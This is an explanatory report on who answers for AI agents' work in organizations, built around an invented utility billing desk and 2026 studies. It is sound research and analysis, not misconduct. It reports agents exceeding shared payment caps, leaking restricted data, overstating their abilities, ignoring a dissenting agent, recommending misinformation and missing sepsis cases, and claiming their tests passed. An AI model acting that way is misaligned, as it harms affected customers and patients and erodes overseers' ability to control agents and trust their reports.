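# Accountability and contestability in organizations where people and AI agents share work

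## What it means to share work with AI agents and to answer for it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools to change things outside itself. A plain chatbot can't make such changes. If it gets a refund rule wrong, it misinforms the customer, whereas an agent with access to the billing system can issue or refuse the refund itself, changing the customer's account.

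Organizations have begun using such agents alongside their staff, often several at a time, each with its own job. A complaint may pass through four agents before an employee sees it, and some complaints never reach an employee. Responsibility follows the work fairly naturally in an ordinary office, because a manager can ask whoever handled the file, but when agents handle some of the steps, someone has to arrange who will answer for them.

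A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a request, such as one to look up an account. Ordinary software around the model checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs it and returns the result, and the model then produces its next step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness. It holds the permissions, the stopping points and the trace, which is the stored record of what an agent received, did and passed on. Much of what matters for accountability therefore depends on choices about the harness, which the deployer (the organization that puts the agent to work) can make even when another company, the developer, built the model.

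### Groups of agents and the people around them

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "AI agent" for a single system and uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that break down a task, delegate the pieces and work for long periods with little supervision. Everyday usage is looser. A plainer term is "multi-agent organization", meaning an organization in which several agents, usually with different tasks, share work with one another and with people.

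The agent that splits up the task is the orchestrator. In a healthcare example from the consultancy Deloitte, a patient wants an urgent appointment and also wants to know the copay, the part of the fee that the patient pays. One agent looks for nearby clinics, another looks up the insurance policy, and the orchestrator merges the results into one reply. Authority passes down with the task. A manager lets the orchestrator use patient records, and the orchestrator lets the policy agent use one of them. This sequence of grants from person to agent to agent is the delegation chain.

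Designers like to name AI agents after human jobs, such as planner, reviewer or manager. Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that the likeness is real but partial. In a group of agents, as in any office, someone or something has to divide the work, hand over partial results and catch errors. But a human reviewer has a professional reputation and can feel responsible for a mistake. A reviewer agent produces reviews because its instructions, permissions and checking rules call for them, and its deployer can copy or reset it with almost no social consequences. People who rely on the job title alone will therefore expect things from the agent that it wasn't built to provide.

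People still have several roles around such a group. Someone sets the goal and the limits, and someone may have to approve an action before it happens. Someone also takes the cases that the agents cannot or should not finish. Escalation is when an agent hands a decision to a person instead of acting on it. Finally, someone receives the result, and that person may never have chosen to deal with an agent. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that sends a message in an employee's name.

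Organizations vary a great deal in how many of these places they fill. *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, a guide for managers by the consultancy McKinsey, describes a range from work that people lead to work that agents do alone. At a beverage company, agents collected customer feedback and product managers decided what to change. At a homebuilder, agents took over administrative work in sales, and sales representatives kept the contract negotiations. At a grocery retailer, agents recommended products directly to shoppers while staff monitored the system's performance. Monitoring can take up a large part of the day. A vice president of engineering at a consumer-products company told Deloitte that at least 30% to 40% of the team's time would shift to observing agents.

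*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Coordinated groups of agents are rarer. When Deloitte surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June 2026, only 15% said their organization was using several orchestrated agents at scale. Deloitte included only organizations that were at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies must be lower.

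These figures are self-reported, many of them by senior executives, and surveys of executives tend to give high estimates. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used any AI technology; it contrasts its figures with an executive survey that put the share of UK firms at 71%. It seems that agents are now common at large companies and that orchestrated groups of them are still the exception, though they will become more common if managers' reported plans come true.

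### Doing, owning, answering and paying

Suppose a restaurant cook uses peanut oil in a dish that the menu lists as nut-free, and a guest ends up in hospital. The cook did the task. The head chef owns it, meaning she decides how the kitchen makes the dish and can take it off the menu. She is also accountable for it, since she has to explain the incident to the proprietor and the food inspector, who can judge her explanation and act on it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair the harm, or to be punished for it, and here much of it will probably fall on the company that runs the restaurant.

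These four ideas can apply separately, but people merge them because they nearly coincide in a small kitchen. A head chef whom nobody ever questions owns the dish without being accountable for it. A shift manager who must face the inspector but cannot change the recipe is accountable for something she does not control, so her explanations will not make the next dish safer. A company can be liable even when its management did nothing wrong, since many legal systems make an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work.

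Agents separate the four further, because the doing moves to software and the other three do not. Liu's examples are law firms, where lawyers stay accountable for advice that agents helped to prepare, and software teams, where engineers stay accountable for what they release. In its guide, McKinsey gives human-led work two lines of accountability, one for the user who applies the agent's output and one for the team that builds and tunes the agent, and expects the two to merge as agents take over more of the work. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because it treats owning an output and being accountable for it as nearly the same thing. For agent work, it seems safer to ask for both explicitly and to give them to one person. An accountable owner is a named person who must answer for a workflow and has the power to change or stop it.

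Deloitte reports that fewer than half of organizations have defined how people and agents should work together, which would include deciding who is accountable for outcomes.

### Accountability needs someone to ask the questions

In a widely used 2007 account, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Shi and DiFranzo apply this account to AI agents and count required correction among the consequences.

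The treasurer of a sports club is an everyday example of accountability. Once a year he presents the accounts to the members' meeting. A member asks why the new nets cost twice as much as last year's, and he explains. The members then vote on whether to accept the accounts, and if they are unhappy, they can make him repay the difference or elect someone else. Accountability requires every part of this process. A treasurer who posts a spreadsheet online but takes no questions provides useful transparency without being accountable to the members.

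An agent's trace, like the treasurer's box of receipts, is evidence that a forum can use if one exists. Shi and DiFranzo looked for both traces and forums in 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly described how agents use tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring traces. Only 4 clearly described a check on the agent's work that was independent of the agent, and only 1 described a way to contest what the agent had done. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have procedures they do not publish, so the count is evidence about what builders choose to write about and cannot establish how many companies lack such procedures.

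The duty to explain has to rest with a person or an organization, not with the agent itself. An agent can produce an explanation when someone asks, but Bovens's account also requires consequences that matter to the actor, and on Liu's description an agent has no career or standing to lose. A deployer can correct an agent, retrain it or switch it off, and should when it goes wrong, but those are things people do to a system and don't count as consequences in this sense.

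### Challenge from the outside

A forum may be a boss, a board or a regulator, and it need not be the person a decision hurt. A company can therefore satisfy its regulator every year while a particular customer never gets her money back. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reviewed and corrected.

Parking fines are contestable in most cities. The notice gives the place, time and alleged offence, along with an address and a deadline for objections, and someone other than the warden can cancel the fine. Suppose the driver objects that a tree hid the sign. The reviewer can check this if the warden had to photograph the sign on the day. If the people who designed the procedure didn't think to require a photograph, the reviewer has none to check when the objection arrives weeks later.

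Kars Alfrink and colleagues made roughly this point in their 2022 work on contestable AI. Shi and DiFranzo report that Alfrink's group treats contestability as a property of a system over its whole life, not as an explanation added after a decision. For example, a complainant who has no reference number for an agent's action cannot easily appeal it, even if the company's policy grants a right of appeal.

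### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and his example was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. Similarly, bakers can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a recipe with times and temperatures only gets a beginner part of the way.

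A lot of what organizations fail to record is less mysterious than this. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) describe a human resources employee who has to work out the official service date of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are scattered across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of the facts conflict, and some are confidential. The people involved could say what they know if asked, but it is hard to know whom to ask and which answer to trust. In workplaces, the term "tacit knowledge" usually also covers what people know from practice and could state but never have. This is worth distinguishing from knowledge people can't put into words, because an afternoon of interviews can recover only the easier kind.

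Either sort can be missing from the documents and databases that a deployer connects to its agents. The leaders Deloitte interviewed named poorly documented and poorly understood processes among the obstacles to using agents.

### An invented example: the billing-dispute desk

A hypothetical utility company receives 1,000 billing disputes a day. An orchestrator passes each dispute through four agents. The intake agent reads the customer's message and finds the account. The account-analysis agent gathers meter readings, charges and payments. The decision agent applies the company's written policy and grants or refuses a correction. The messaging agent writes to the customer.

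Three case handlers work at the desk under a desk manager. Each handler has six hours a day for reviews and needs about six minutes to examine a dispute properly, which comes to 60 disputes per handler and 180 for the desk. This is the desk's verification capacity, the number of decisions that people can examine and understand in a given time. Decisions on the other 820 disputes go out without anyone properly examining them. If the handlers skimmed these, they might approve many that they would have stopped with time to think.

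One of the handlers has learned over the years that when the company replaces a meter in one district, the billing system charges the customer for both the old and new meters over the same weeks. No document mentions this, and she corrects these bills by hand when she sees them. This is the easier kind of unwritten knowledge to record, since she could explain the rule in a short email if anyone asked. Her ability to spot an affected bill before checking the meter dates is probably closer to what Polanyi had in mind.

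A customer in that district complains that her bill has doubled. The account-analysis agent finds two sets of readings, each valid for its own meter. The decision agent compares the charges with the readings, finds that they match, and rejects her complaint. Within minutes she receives a polite letter with the wrong answer, even though each agent followed its instructions.

The agents did the work. The desk manager presumably owns the workflow, but "in charge" doesn't specify whether she may switch off the decision agent herself or may only ask the IT department to do it. If she may only ask, she is not an accountable owner. The company would normally owe the customer the money. How far the law treats an agent's letter as the company's own word is a separate question.

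Whether this customer gets a correct bill depends on several conditions. Someone must have the authority to decide what the decision agent may refuse without asking, and others must be able to find out what was granted and by whom. The decision also requires judgment, which here means the handler's knowledge of the district and enough time to use it. If the agents lack that judgment, the case must be escalated to a person while the refusal can still be stopped. If the messaging agent promises a credit on the next bill, something in the company's systems must actually put it there. A person must also be answerable for the refusal and explain it to someone able to demand a change. If all of this fails, the customer needs a way to challenge the bill that she can find and use, and a reviewer who can look past the matching readings and correct it.

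## How groups of agents lose expert judgment and unwritten knowledge

At the invented billing desk, four agents followed their instructions and the customer still got the wrong answer. Inspecting the agents individually would not reveal the fault, because it lies in how they share the work and in what none of them could have known. Researchers have found several ways that groups of agents fail like this, and each needs a different fix. They have also found tasks on which groups do better than a single agent, so deployers need to know which kind of task they have.

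### No agent has the whole problem

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent built on the same model. They wrote twelve tasks in which the best answer for the business tends to harm someone. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested.

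In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of agents had to write a business proposal. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote up the result. The scenarios came from real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, the agents had to propose ways for a regional bank to grow its profits. In the real case, the lender Countrywide Financial had grown its profits through discriminatory lending.

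The researchers gave the other two tasks to a team of coding agents. One was to write a program that recommends the 50 news articles likely to draw the most views from a collection. The researchers had given false articles in that collection higher expected view counts. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

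The groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better for the business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy groups scored 0.55 higher on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, defined here as following the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. In the news task, the groups scored 0.09 higher on views and 0.14 lower on ethics because they recommended more misinformation. In the sepsis task, they scored 0.16 higher on business value because they saved money, and 0.15 lower on ethics because they missed more cases.

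A language model graded the consultancy proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from a group. The human ratings averaged 0.38 for groups and 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the gap.

The transcripts suggest why the groups did worse. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents assigned to financial projections or web searches did their work without mentioning any. Single agents, which saw the whole request, always considered ethics explicitly. In the news task, 30 of 50 single-agent programs combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 group programs relied on the model's predictions alone. When a consultancy agent objected, the others ignored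 its emails and then stopped writing to it.

In these tasks the missing constraint was ethics, but any constraint could go missing if nobody writes it into a subtask. At the billing desk, no agent's instructions include the rule that a customer should pay for her electricity only once, presumably because the people who wrote the instructions thought it too obvious to mention.

This explanation rests on reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues did not run an experiment that changed only how finely the task was divided. When they varied the consultancy's size, roles and structure across 90 versions, the gap changed little. The choice of model mattered more. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank to about 0.05 in the consultancy and 0.01 in the sepsis task, and most of the groups' business advantage disappeared too. In the news task, the gap stayed at 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4 showed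 large gaps, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. A deployer therefore can't infer how a group will behave from tests of the model alone, in either direction.

Agents can break a shared limit even when each of them can see the running total. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 in compensation, while company policy capped the total at $40 per quarter. They tested ten models, most of them from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 47 of 60 runs the agents together broke the cap, though no single payment exceeded $20. In one run the customer had already received $40 when the billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15 more. Both agents had seen the total and still paid, so they needed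 a payment system that would refuse payments above the cap.

### Handoffs drop the doubt

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents passing information along preserve the difference between "Finance is probably fine with 18%" and "Finance approved 18%," which commit a company to very different things. In their simulated contract renewal, a finance manager says he is inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. One agent summarizes the discussion, others update the customer record and the sales forecast, and another drafts an email that a sales agent may send to the customer.

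Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out how tentative the manager's support was, but only 3 misstated whether the company had approved the discount. The customer record misstated this in 43 of 150 runs, and the error most often appeared first in the record's status field. In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

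One agent likely drops "probably" from a summary without writing anything false, and the next agent has to fill in a status field with no sign that the matter is still open. Factual details held up much better. The scope of the offer was wrong in at most 3.3% of documents at any step, so a supervisor who spot-checks names and figures would find the records in good order. Later steps also caught many of the errors. In 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared during a handoff, it never reached the customer.

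Something similar could have happened at the billing desk. Suppose the customer had written, "I think someone changed my meter in March, but I'm not sure." An intake agent told to report the account number and type of complaint might pass on "bill too high" and lose the best clue in the case. Deployers can prevent some of this by designing records that keep each claim's source and uncertainty with it.

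Ma and colleagues define 13 such risks, grouped by the step of the work where they arise. They tested one from each group.

| Step in the work | What can go wrong | Failure tested, and how often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents act, each within its own limit | Together they break a shared limit; two agents keep approving each other's requests; the same agents keep taking scarce resources | Payments exceeded the shared cap: 47 of 60 runs |
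| Review and sign-off | Reviewers follow rank over evidence; the majority leaves an expert's dissent out of the record | Reviewers repeated a powerful vice president's false claim: 24 of 120 runs |
| Handoffs, summaries and records | Meaning changes; evidence goes missing; several confirmations come from one source | The customer email misstated the discount's status: 38 of 150 runs |
| Delegation | An agent returns more than the requester may see; nobody owns a required check; an agent oversteps its role | Restricted data reached the requester: 70 of 90 runs |
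| Choosing an agent by its claimed ability | Work goes to a confident agent over a capable one; agents overstate their ability to win work | A contract review bypassed the qualified reviewer: 149 of 240 runs |

The researchers built these workflows to bring out the failures, so the rates do not estimate how often real companies have the same problems. The problems are not limited to one developer's models. Four of the five failures occurred with all ten models tested, and the fifth, misplaced trust in the vice president, occurred with six.

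### Discussion averages away the expert

Some systems let agents discuss a case and agree on an answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a group does as well as its best member. One task was a classic exercise for human teams, in which a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. The researchers gave one of four agents the expert reasoning about each item. The agents formed individual opinions, discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted. The group's error was how far its rank for each item was from NASA's, added up over all 15 items.

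The groups made 79% more error than the expert agent alone. The researchers then told each group which agent was the expert, using prompts tuned to make the others defer. The excess error was 82%, which was not a real change given the spread of the results. In a similar exercise about a fire on a yacht, the excess was 56% when the groups weren't told who the expert was and 59% when they were. In a third task, a student election in which one agent held facts that the others lacked, naming the expert lowered the excess from 99% to 74%. So the groups' main difficulty was using the expert, more than identifying it.

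Pappu and colleagues also compared groups of two, four and eight agents. In all three tasks, the larger groups fell further behind the expert agent, even when that agent was identified to the group.

A transcript from the moon task shows how this happens. The expert agent wanted to keep a portable heater low on the list, since the crew was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits regulated temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points and proposed eighth place as a compromise. Groups that compromised more did worse on the moon and election tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 between compromise and excess error. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to make models agreeable are part of the cause, though they did not test this. They cite earlier studies which found that human groups do about as well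 as their expert once they know who it is.

All of these results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested groups that drew on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The paper's best-known figures, shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1%, come from these later-model groups. They compare each group with an ideal one that answers correctly whenever any member has a correct answer, and the groups in that comparison did not know who the expert was.

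Compared with the best single model, groups that didn't know which member was the expert scored slightly lower on four tests and 10.5 percentage points lower on mathematics. Groups that did know beat the best single model on four of the five tests, a more hopeful result than the paper's abstract suggests. But the researchers identified the expert for each question from how the models performed on that question, which a deployer can't do for a new case.

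Averaging gives every member similar weight, which makes a group hard to mislead but also makes it hard for the group to learn from an expert. When one agent was told to sabotage the moon and yacht tasks, the group's results hardly suffered, perhaps because the others diluted its advice as well.

This would work badly for the billing desk. Suppose the company gives one agent the handler's rule about replaced meters and lets four agents discuss the doubled bill. The informed agent proposes refunding the whole duplicate charge, and the other three propose no refund. If they settle on half because it looks like a fair compromise, the customer still pays for electricity she never used.

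Rank and confidence can also override expertise. In one workflow that Ma and colleagues built, someone blamed a service outage on an outside vendor, although the incident records showed an internal cause. Reviewer agents repeated the claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, but in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer, and in the latter case they also opened fewer of the records. In another workflow, an orchestrator chose among three agents to review a contract, and only the legal agent could open the company policies that the review required. The orchestrator relied on the agents' own descriptions of their abilities and failed to choose the legal agent in 149 of 240 runs. Later steps limited much of the damage, and the whole chain of failures continued through to approval in only 6 runs.

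### Agents that agree because they share errors

To catch wrong decisions, the company could add one reviewer agent to the billing desk, or five, at little expense. Whether this helps depends on how often the agents are wrong about the same cases.

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for a similar problem, since interviews with ten people from one village tell them less than interviews with ten people from ten villages. Suppose that n agents each estimate a quantity, such as the refund that a customer should get, and that their errors are equally large on average. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If one agent's error has variance s², the average of n estimates has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates has an error variance of s²/m.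 Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five agents with a correlation of r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent opinions. A hundred such agents count as about 1.66, and the limit for any number of them is 1/r, or about 1.67. Lowering the correlation raises the count far more than adding agents does. Five agents with r = 0.2 count as about 2.8. The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and a deployer would have to estimate r from cases where it knows the right answer.

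Liu uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for agents that appear to judge independently but don't. Five agents that share a model, a prompt and a set of documents may be less diverse than two agents with different models and different evidence. In Liu's simulation, adding agents to a free-form debate was never worthwhile, whether their errors were strongly or weakly correlated. Larger groups were worthwhile when communication was structured, especially if the errors were less correlated. These results partly reflect the simulation's assumptions, but they agree with the formula.

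Using different models in a group can help because they can fail on different questions. When Pappu and colleagues tested a group on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best single model answered 29% correctly, while at least one member was right on 47.5%. But without knowing whom to trust, the group scored 28%, so its discussion made almost no use of these differences.

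The formula also covers only errors that scatter around the right answer. Averaging does not reduce an error that every agent makes in the same direction. At the billing desk, every reviewer agent would uphold the refusal, whatever model it used, because the fact about meter replacements isn't in the data. Ma and colleagues define a similar risk, which they did not test, in which three departments approve a purchase, all citing the same dashboard, and the record lists three independent confirmations. A reviewer would need a different source, such as the date a technician installed the new meter, to give an independent second opinion on the doubled bill.

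### Knowledge that never reaches the agents

An agent can draw on its model's training, its instructions, the documents and databases that the deployer connects, and any stored memory of earlier cases. None of these contains the handler's knowledge of the district. The billing system records her corrections, but only as unexplained adjustments to other customers' accounts. The account-analysis agent reads one account at a time, so it would not normally read them.

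Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* that this is a general weakness of systems that copy a company's hierarchy. Their example is ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play executives, programmers and testers. In a human company, they argue, the hierarchy works because people remember past decisions. If a manager asks for a feature that contradicts an earlier decision, a developer will notice and object. In a simulated company, an agent in the manager's role may turn a vague request into a detailed but mistaken specification. The developer agent has no history to check the specification against, so it builds the product as described, and the testing agent confirms that the two match. The paper calls the result a "phantom bureaucracy".

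The billing desk fits this description. An experienced employee in the decision agent's place might remember three similar complaints from the same district and hold back the refusal.

Even so, the evidence for the argument is thin, because Wang and colleagues illustrate it with imagined cases and measure nothing. They also attribute part of the problem to poor memory systems, which developers can improve. If memory were the whole problem, connecting an agent to enough records would solve it. Wang and colleagues also accept that human-like roles help people follow what a system does and hold someone accountable for it.

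A field study at Google makes that doubtful. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams used over five months. The agent took part in team chats, had a separate memory for each team and could read folders the team shared with it. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. They studied one agent among people, so their findings don't depend on handoffs between agents.

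The agent often had the right documents but misjudged how much weight to give them, treating every file in a shared folder as equally current and citing old or speculative notes as if they settled the matter. In one team, it mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions and left so many comments that developers spent part of a morning dealing with them. It tagged another team's vice president in 16 software bugs. When a colleague asked how someone's poster was coming along, it posted a link to the draft, which its author had not wanted anyone to see yet.

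Nobody had written down that the old notes were obsolete or the draft private, because the people on the team knew. In Qadri and colleagues' account, much of what the agent lacked was this kind of knowledge about the records. Some people still found it very useful for summarizing discussions and tracking projects, and one called it a "lifesaver". The researchers chose people for their differing opinions of the agent, so the interviews show what kinds of mistakes it made but not how common they were.

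### Where groups of agents do better

A single agent is not the better choice for every job, because a group can search more widely by having different agents try different approaches at once. In the sepsis task, Shen and colleagues found that single agents mostly used the simplest method, asking a language model directly about each patient. Groups tried a wider range of methods, including giving the model worked examples first. With Claude Opus 4.1, this wider search produced the cheapest treatment policies, but these also missed the most sepsis.

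According to Liu, a group of agents is worth using when a task divides into fairly separate parts, someone can check the results, and the agents bring different evidence. The benefits must outweigh the added work of passing information between agents and checking that it arrived intact. Liu's main support is a simulation of 8,000 office tasks. Its design assumed that dividing and checking work helps, so it shows what follows from that assumption but doesn't independently test it.

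Liu also ran a small trial with real models on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and research summaries. With commercial models, a single agent scored 92 out of 100 for quality, agents that wrote their evidence to a shared record scored 94, and agents that passed work from one to the next scored 89. With only 12 runs of each setup, these differences may be due to chance, and both kinds of group cost considerably more to run than the single agent. With weaker open-source models, passing work from one agent to the next raised quality from 69 to 76, over 8 runs of each setup. It seems plausible that a group helps most when a single agent would struggle, and adds little when one strong model can already do the job.

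A group of agents can handle many billing disputes well. If a customer says the company charged the wrong rate, one agent can find the contract, another can recalculate the bill, and anyone can check the arithmetic. This approach fails on the doubled bill, which looks just as easy to divide and check, because the agents can only check whether the charges match the readings, and they match even when the answer is wrong. Only someone who knows about the meters can tell the two kinds of dispute apart.

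### Recovering unwritten knowledge from work records

If the missing knowledge left traces in old emails, chats and corrected bills, software might be able to recover it. The agent at Google, which was partly an attempt to do this, could turn a chat about a software fault into documentation and update a team's knowledge base from its discussions. But it sometimes made documents out of casual brainstorming, and one person told Qadri and colleagues that nobody ever opened them. Qadri and colleagues did not compare what the agent had captured with what the team knew, so we can't tell from their study how much of that knowledge was recovered.

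Wang and colleagues propose storing the memory in the work itself. When an agent adds a temporary fix to a program, the system would attach a marker that fades once the original problem stops occurring. Later agents could use the faded marker as a sign that they can remove the fix. This might preserve the reasons for agents' future actions, but it would not recover what the handler already knows. The only demonstration is another imagined case.

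Stronger evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced software that suggested replies during chats. Its developer had trained it on earlier conversations. Workers with the software resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most and the most experienced gained little, which suggests that the software had captured some of what good workers do and made it available to others.

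That does capture some knowledge, and it may include habits that the best workers could not have described. But these habits appeared repeatedly in text, in conversations whose outcomes the company knew. The study measured productivity and did not check whether the software had learned any particular rule or the reason behind it. Rare exceptions are harder to capture because they leave few examples. People will also choose to keep some knowledge out of the records. At Google, people moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where the agent could not read them.

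At the billing desk, a search through past corrections might show that one handler keeps reducing bills in the same district shortly after a meter replacement. The reason could be a billing fault, a local discount or the handler's unusual generosity, so someone would have to ask her. The company could then add the rule she describes to the decision agent's instructions. Her ability to spot odd bills, which might catch the next fault before anyone has a rule for it, would be harder to transfer. She keeps that ability only by working on real disputes, so a company that sends nearly all of them to agents will gradually have less expert knowledge to record.

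## How human reviewers lose the time and skill to judge

Organizations often respond to agents' mistakes by having a person approve each decision. This helps only if the person can tell a good decision from a bad one, which requires enough time for each case and skill gained through practice. Agents produce decisions faster than anyone can read them, and the shortage of time becomes obvious on the first busy day. Agents also take over the routine work on which people used to learn, and the resulting loss of skill can go unnoticed for years.

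### Authority without the time to understand

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what happens when people approve decisions faster than they can understand them. In their model, a person needs both authority and capacity to be responsible for a decision. She has authority if the company's rules give her the formal right to decide, even if she doesn't understand the case. She has capacity if she can work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on and how it could be wrong. An expert lacks capacity if she has only ten seconds, or if she has an hour but can see only an agent's summary.

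A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision D has taken effect and nobody has both. Writing E for any person or body:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

The same person needs both the authority to overturn a decision and the knowledge to judge it. If the desk manager may overturn a refusal but doesn't know about the meters, and the handler knows about the meters but never sees the file, neither can properly review the refusal.

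Whether this happens often depends on two rates. G is the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H, the desk's verification capacity, is the number that people can properly verify. A company can raise G by running more agents, while H grows roughly in line with the number of reviewers. As long as G is no larger than H, every decision can get full attention. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some factor τ, reviewers have too little time to understand each decision. They then perform what the paper calls ritual review, in which they still click "approve" but the click no longer depends on what is in the case.

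At the invented billing desk, the agents make 1,000 decisions (G) in the time the handlers can examine 180 (H). Suppose the company requires a handler to approve all 1,000. Three handlers with six hours each would have about 65 seconds per case instead of six minutes. That is enough time to read the complaint and the agents' conclusion, but not to compare the date of a meter replacement with the billing periods, which is how a handler would find the double charge. A refusal that missed the double charge then goes out with an experienced employee's approval on file, and the file looks the same as if she had examined the case.

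### More green lights, less inspection

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks, a manager's likely response to this problem, can make it worse. Their example is continuous integration, software that automatically builds and tests each change to a program and shows a green mark if everything passes. A change can get the mark even if the tests don't cover the right things or the change doesn't do what anyone wanted. But looking at the mark takes a second and reading the code takes much longer, so a reviewer who is short of time will rely on the mark. Adding checks gives her more marks to look at without giving her more time to read the code.

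They also describe a slower effect. As reviewers get used to the marks, the office adapts its screens and expectations to the marks, and people stop opening the original material even when they could. H itself then falls, although the company employs as many reviewers as before.

Some passing marks are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent may write that its tests passed, and the next program may look only for those words before showing green. If something later goes wrong, the reviewer can cite the green mark, even though it may show only that the agent said its tests passed.

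In the case of the doubled bill, the charges would pass a check against the readings, and a hurried handler would take that as a reason to move on.

Added checks can save an overloaded reviewer work, so Romanchuk and Bondar go too far when they treat such checks as harmful to any overloaded reviewer. Suppose recalculating the bill takes a handler two of her six minutes per dispute and software can do it reliably. She then needs only four minutes, and the desk's capacity rises from 180 to 270 disputes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is otherwise pessimistic about human review but recommends automated checks for properties that need no judgment. The effect of a check seems to depend on whether it replaces a step or only makes the reviewer feel that she can skip one.

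### Where the argument is too strict

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and write that their conclusion follows from their assumptions alone. Given their definitions, it does, because if someone must approve every decision and nobody has time to understand them, people will approve decisions they don't understand. It is unclear how closely real offices fit these assumptions. They also limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. A refused refund is a borderline case, since the company can reverse it, but only if the customer persists.

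The paper's most doubtful claim is that review collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of getting gradually worse. This would be true if every case needed the same minimum time and reviewers divided their time equally. Suppose a handler needs at least three minutes to understand any dispute, so that τ is 2. At 360 disputes a day, each case gets three minutes, and at 400 none does. But real disputes vary, and a handler can settle a misread digit in a minute, so as the load grows she would first stop understanding the complicated cases. Faced with 1,000 disputes, she might also examine 180 properly and approve the rest without examining them, in which case the vacuum covers only those 820 decisions.

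The limited evidence available suggests a gradual change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source software. Over seven months in 2025, the share of changes they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When the researchers divided the reviews into ten steps by experience, approval rose unevenly, with no sudden jump. This doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which reviewers stop judging carefully, because an average over 400 people would look smooth even if each of them reached that point at a different moment. The study also tracked how many reviews people had done, not how many they had to do per hour.

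A more practical objection is that a company can know how its agents are doing without examining every case. Factories have inspected random samples of their output since the 1920s. Suppose one handler spends each day examining 60 decisions drawn at random from that day's 1,000. If 15 of the 300 she sees in a five-day week are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. The company can act on that estimate by stopping the decision agent. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this kind of solution, provided somebody takes responsibility for the whole batch.

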